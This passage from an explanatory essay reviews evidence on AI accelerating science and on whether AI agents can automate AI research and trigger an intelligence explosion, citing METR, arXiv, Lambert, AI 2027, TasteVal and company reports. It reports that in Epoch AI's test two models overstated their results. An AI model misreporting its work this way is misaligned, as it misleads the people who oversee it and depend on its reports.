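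They found that the availability of data best explained where scientists used AI. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe a case in which AI supplied the missing data. After AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins with no known structure, basic research on them grew by 15 to 40% relative to proteins whose structure was already known. So in this case AI drew scientists towards neglected topics. Early drug development has not shown a similar shift so far.

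### Are discoveries coming faster?

Paper counts are a poor measure of discovery, so in August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, counted discoveries more directly. Its note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, looks for changes in the pace of discovery around January 2026.

The sharpest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker might exploit. Developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But many of these flaws were minor. Of the 15 cURL flaws credited to AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have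 used grew only 10%. That gap may shrink, since attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. More papers need not mean more discoveries, so METR also looked at lists of open problems. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved just under two of Ben Green's 100 open problems a year. By August 2026 they had solved two more and half of a third, with AI responsible for one of the full solutions and the half. These numbers are small, but METR published its note before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs.

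Progress in optimisation showed no clear acceleration. METR followed seven records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the best proven bound on the time needed to multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of them. The authors found the lack of clear acceleration puzzling, because others had reported that AI could easily beat existing records. They suggest that people may spend more money on finding vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit AI better, or that companies may keep their improvements secret.

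AI agents gathered the note's data, and the authors expect some mistakes remain. A more basic limit is that counting requires discoveries that people can identify and compare, and these are mostly in fields where results are easy to check. The note therefore says little about biology or chemistry, and a count of solved problems doesn't measure how many people understand the solutions.

### Limits on papers

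arXiv's own figures show how quickly output has grown. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The last of these months also brought almost 9,000 requests for support, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap.

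Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up too much of the volunteer moderators' time. Good papers can wait for days or weeks as a result. This resembles the shortage of attention that Narayanan and Kapoor described. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, reports a similar problem at journals, where careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

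The cap has not stopped the growth. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October. The blogger telescoper (2026) had pointed out that large collaborations can get around the limit because it applies only to the submitter. October's total alone cannot show whether the cap worked, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. In a newsletter post, Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap in principle, arguing that moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record, even though scientists can honestly work much faster with AI.

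## Can AI do the judging that AI research needs?

arXiv's moderators cannot judge papers as fast as AI helps people write them. AI companies have a similar shortage in their own laboratories. Their agents can write code and run experiments day and night, but somebody still has to decide which experiments deserve the computing power and what the results mean. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on whether AI systems can acquire this kind of judgement, or taste.

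### The loop behind an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve their successors faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. In the full version, an AI system designs its successor without human help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved this yet, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

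If AI systems did all the research on AI software, progress could either speed up or slow down. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same chips, but each further improvement is harder to find. Forecasters use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, and slows down if r is below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. These suggest a substantial chance that r is above 1, but their uncertainty ranges also extend well below 1, and they rely on poor measures of research effort, such as counts of papers.

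Research judgement matters to the loop because experiments use scarce chips and take time. Even a very fast programmer has to wait for a training run to finish, but choosing better experiments reduces the number of runs needed. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats this judgement, or "taste", as a multiplier on computing power. It quotes the forecast AI 2027, which predicts sharply diminishing returns unless AI systems get better at selecting experiments.

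### Lambert's case against a runaway loop

AI 2027 is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which coding agents become AI researchers and multiply the speed of AI progress. Lambert replied in April 2025 in an Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, arguing that automated research optimises narrow signals, such as a benchmark score or the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Human researchers, he argued, also look through the data, build intuitions and risk large training runs on a hunch. In his view, optimising a score would never have led anyone to train GPT-3. He also repeated Patel's question about why models had made no discoveries, which the proofs of 2026 have since made out of date.

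Lambert's best example comes from Tülu 3, a model he helped build. A small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by trying to raise a single score. But an agent that measured many abilities after every run might have detected the improvement too, so the example is better evidence against relying on one score than against automated research.

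In March 2026 Lambert developed the argument in *Lossy self-improvement*, also in Interconnects. By then he accepted that models were becoming central to AI development and would automate engineering and much basic research. But an explosion requires models to keep improving themselves, with each improvement larger than the last and no efficiency lost in the process. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

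Some of the friction arises because automated research is narrow, while a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert says the last 1 to 3% of performance accounts for over 90% of the difficulty of the final training stages. During his doctorate, people were very excited about AutoML, software that searches for good model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

Adding agents also brings diminishing returns. Copies of the same model tend to propose similar solutions, and they all depend on the same few people for direction. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 tasks a day. This limit would disappear if an AI system had the research judgement to set good tasks itself.

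Finally, people decide who gets the computing power, and Lambert thinks companies are unlikely to give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of it to use as they like, though he considers this a lesser obstacle. In the 2025 essay, he also pointed out that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 AI chips to train Llama 3. He argued that companies would not use so many chips to serve customers if more research reliably led to explosive progress.

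In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned whether the field's central ideas were changing any faster, even though the number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years. The transformer, the design behind most language models, had dominated for most of a decade. They thought automation would probably take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins.

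### How much work would be left for people?

In a long reply to the first Interconnects essay, a reader who thinks a rapid explosion is likely points out that AI 2027 already allows for much of what Lambert says. AI 2027 assumes that fully automated coding would make AI research only about 5 times as fast, and the reader's own guess is closer to 3. In the AI 2027 scenario, research becomes 25 times as fast only when AI systems beat the best human researchers at the whole job, including messy work with data and the search for new paradigms. The scenario assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from fully automated coding to that stage.

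At the second stage, a fifth of the available computing power would run 200,000 copies of the AI researcher at 40 times human speed, equivalent to about 8 million workers. Only a 25-fold gain from so many workers already implies steep diminishing returns. The commenter also rejects the argument about computing power. If AI researchers quickly made models much cheaper to run, the savings would pay for the chips they used, so present spending is weak evidence of what companies would do after full automation.

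Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Lambert uses for parallel agents, helps to locate the disagreement:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI takes over, and s is how many times faster AI does that share. The table uses round numbers for illustration, and they do not come from AI 2027.

| Share automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
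|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 5-fold |
| 98% | 8.5-fold | 33.6-fold | 50-fold |

If AI takes over 80% of the work, the other 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole job can go at most 5 times as fast. At 98%, the limit is 50 times. Once AI is fast, automating more of the job therefore helps much more than making the AI faster.

Lambert thinks the remaining work contains most of what matters, namely intuition and handling complexity. The commenter thinks AI systems can learn this part as well. At least in small experiments, a company can measure whether an idea improved a model and reward the AI that proposed it. It can also train AI systems to forecast the results of training runs. Lambert replied that he did not accept even the 5-fold starting point, and faster research comes more from computing power than from ability. If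 so, researchers spend much of the remaining time waiting for experiments, and good judgement helps mainly by making some of them unnecessary.

### Agents on open research questions

Researchers began to test this directly in 2026, when Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The papers' original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

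They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but not because of the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help, although most of the study's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped good ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind could work. One of the original authors called that conclusion "a huge leap".

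The agents could also ask AI reviewers for criticism. Their own reviewing system never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the human experts' objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. It's unclear whether the system could guide an agent to better work, because it reviewed no good papers and may reject everything.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan is also an author, and the core team acknowledges that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Still, the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures.

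Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test with a clearer measure of success and described it in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the 2% may understate the underlying model's ability. Two newer models did better, though they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

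The newest models also fall short in ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee (*Our latest work*, 2026).

### Can models choose good experiments?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested part of research judgement separately from coding. In their benchmark, the model under test describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second, fixed agent writes the code and runs it. There are eight AI research tasks, each with a clear score. In a sample task that the benchmark itself does not use, the researcher has to choose the best training text from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Models and people both get 40 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The benchmark then compares how much computing time each needs to reach the same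 score:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best attempt on each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

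This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only carry out experiments that people choose. But the transcripts show a weakness like the one in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance.

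The clear scores also helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts never had to work without the score, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people who also lacked it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality. Most adjusted or combined known techniques, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the check does not distinguish the models from experts. Two days on one chip may be too little time and computing power to invent something new.

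The commenter's idea of teaching models to forecast results also looks feasible. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the lowest error that random variation allows.

TasteVal does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark comes closer. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model picks the better proposal in each pair. The experts' first ratings matched other researchers' views only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussing the ratings and keeping only the confident ones raised this to 68%. Anthropic separately estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%. These answers are opinions, and nobody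 carried out the research to see which were right. Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, but neither they nor AI researchers have a comparable way to check whether a question is good.

### Reports from inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

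Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

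These reports can all be true. If OpenAI's research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks and agents did 46% of them instantly, Amdahl's law would still limit the speed-up to about 1.9-fold. Real research also includes longer projects and waiting for training runs, and people spend time instructing agents and checking their work.

DeepMind's two statements are also compatible. Bloom and colleagues found that many fields need ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate. If this is true of AI research, AI systems could account for a large part of recent gains by supplying much of the extra effort, while the overall rate of progress stays the same. That would be close to what Lambert predicted.

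A steady index could also be out of date. *Expenditure horizon* (Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that faster progress shows up only once the improved models exist, and that AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of people and computing power. The same delay affects METR's August finding of no clear rise in optimisation discoveries. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

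According to The Decoder, Anthropic goes further, saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions and that Claude can handle the incremental work between paradigm shifts. But that percentage does not measure how much each decision matters. The decision to build the first reasoning models affected AI progress more than thousands of choices about individual experiments, and Lambert's argument is about decisions of that size.

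### What the results mean for forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into two existing forecasts and call the results naive extrapolations. In the first, the AI Futures Model by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the share of simulations in which better research taste alone keeps speeding up progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This calculation assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments, an assumption TasteVal does not test.

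The second is an economic model by Cunningham and other colleagues. In its original version, AI helped researchers too little to keep the loop going, but that version left out research taste. With the TasteVal trend included, the loop sustains itself under most of the model's assumptions if AI runs all the experiments and companies spend nothing on human researchers. If people still receive a third of research spending, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. So AI could do most of the research without causing an explosion if companies still needed many people for the rest.
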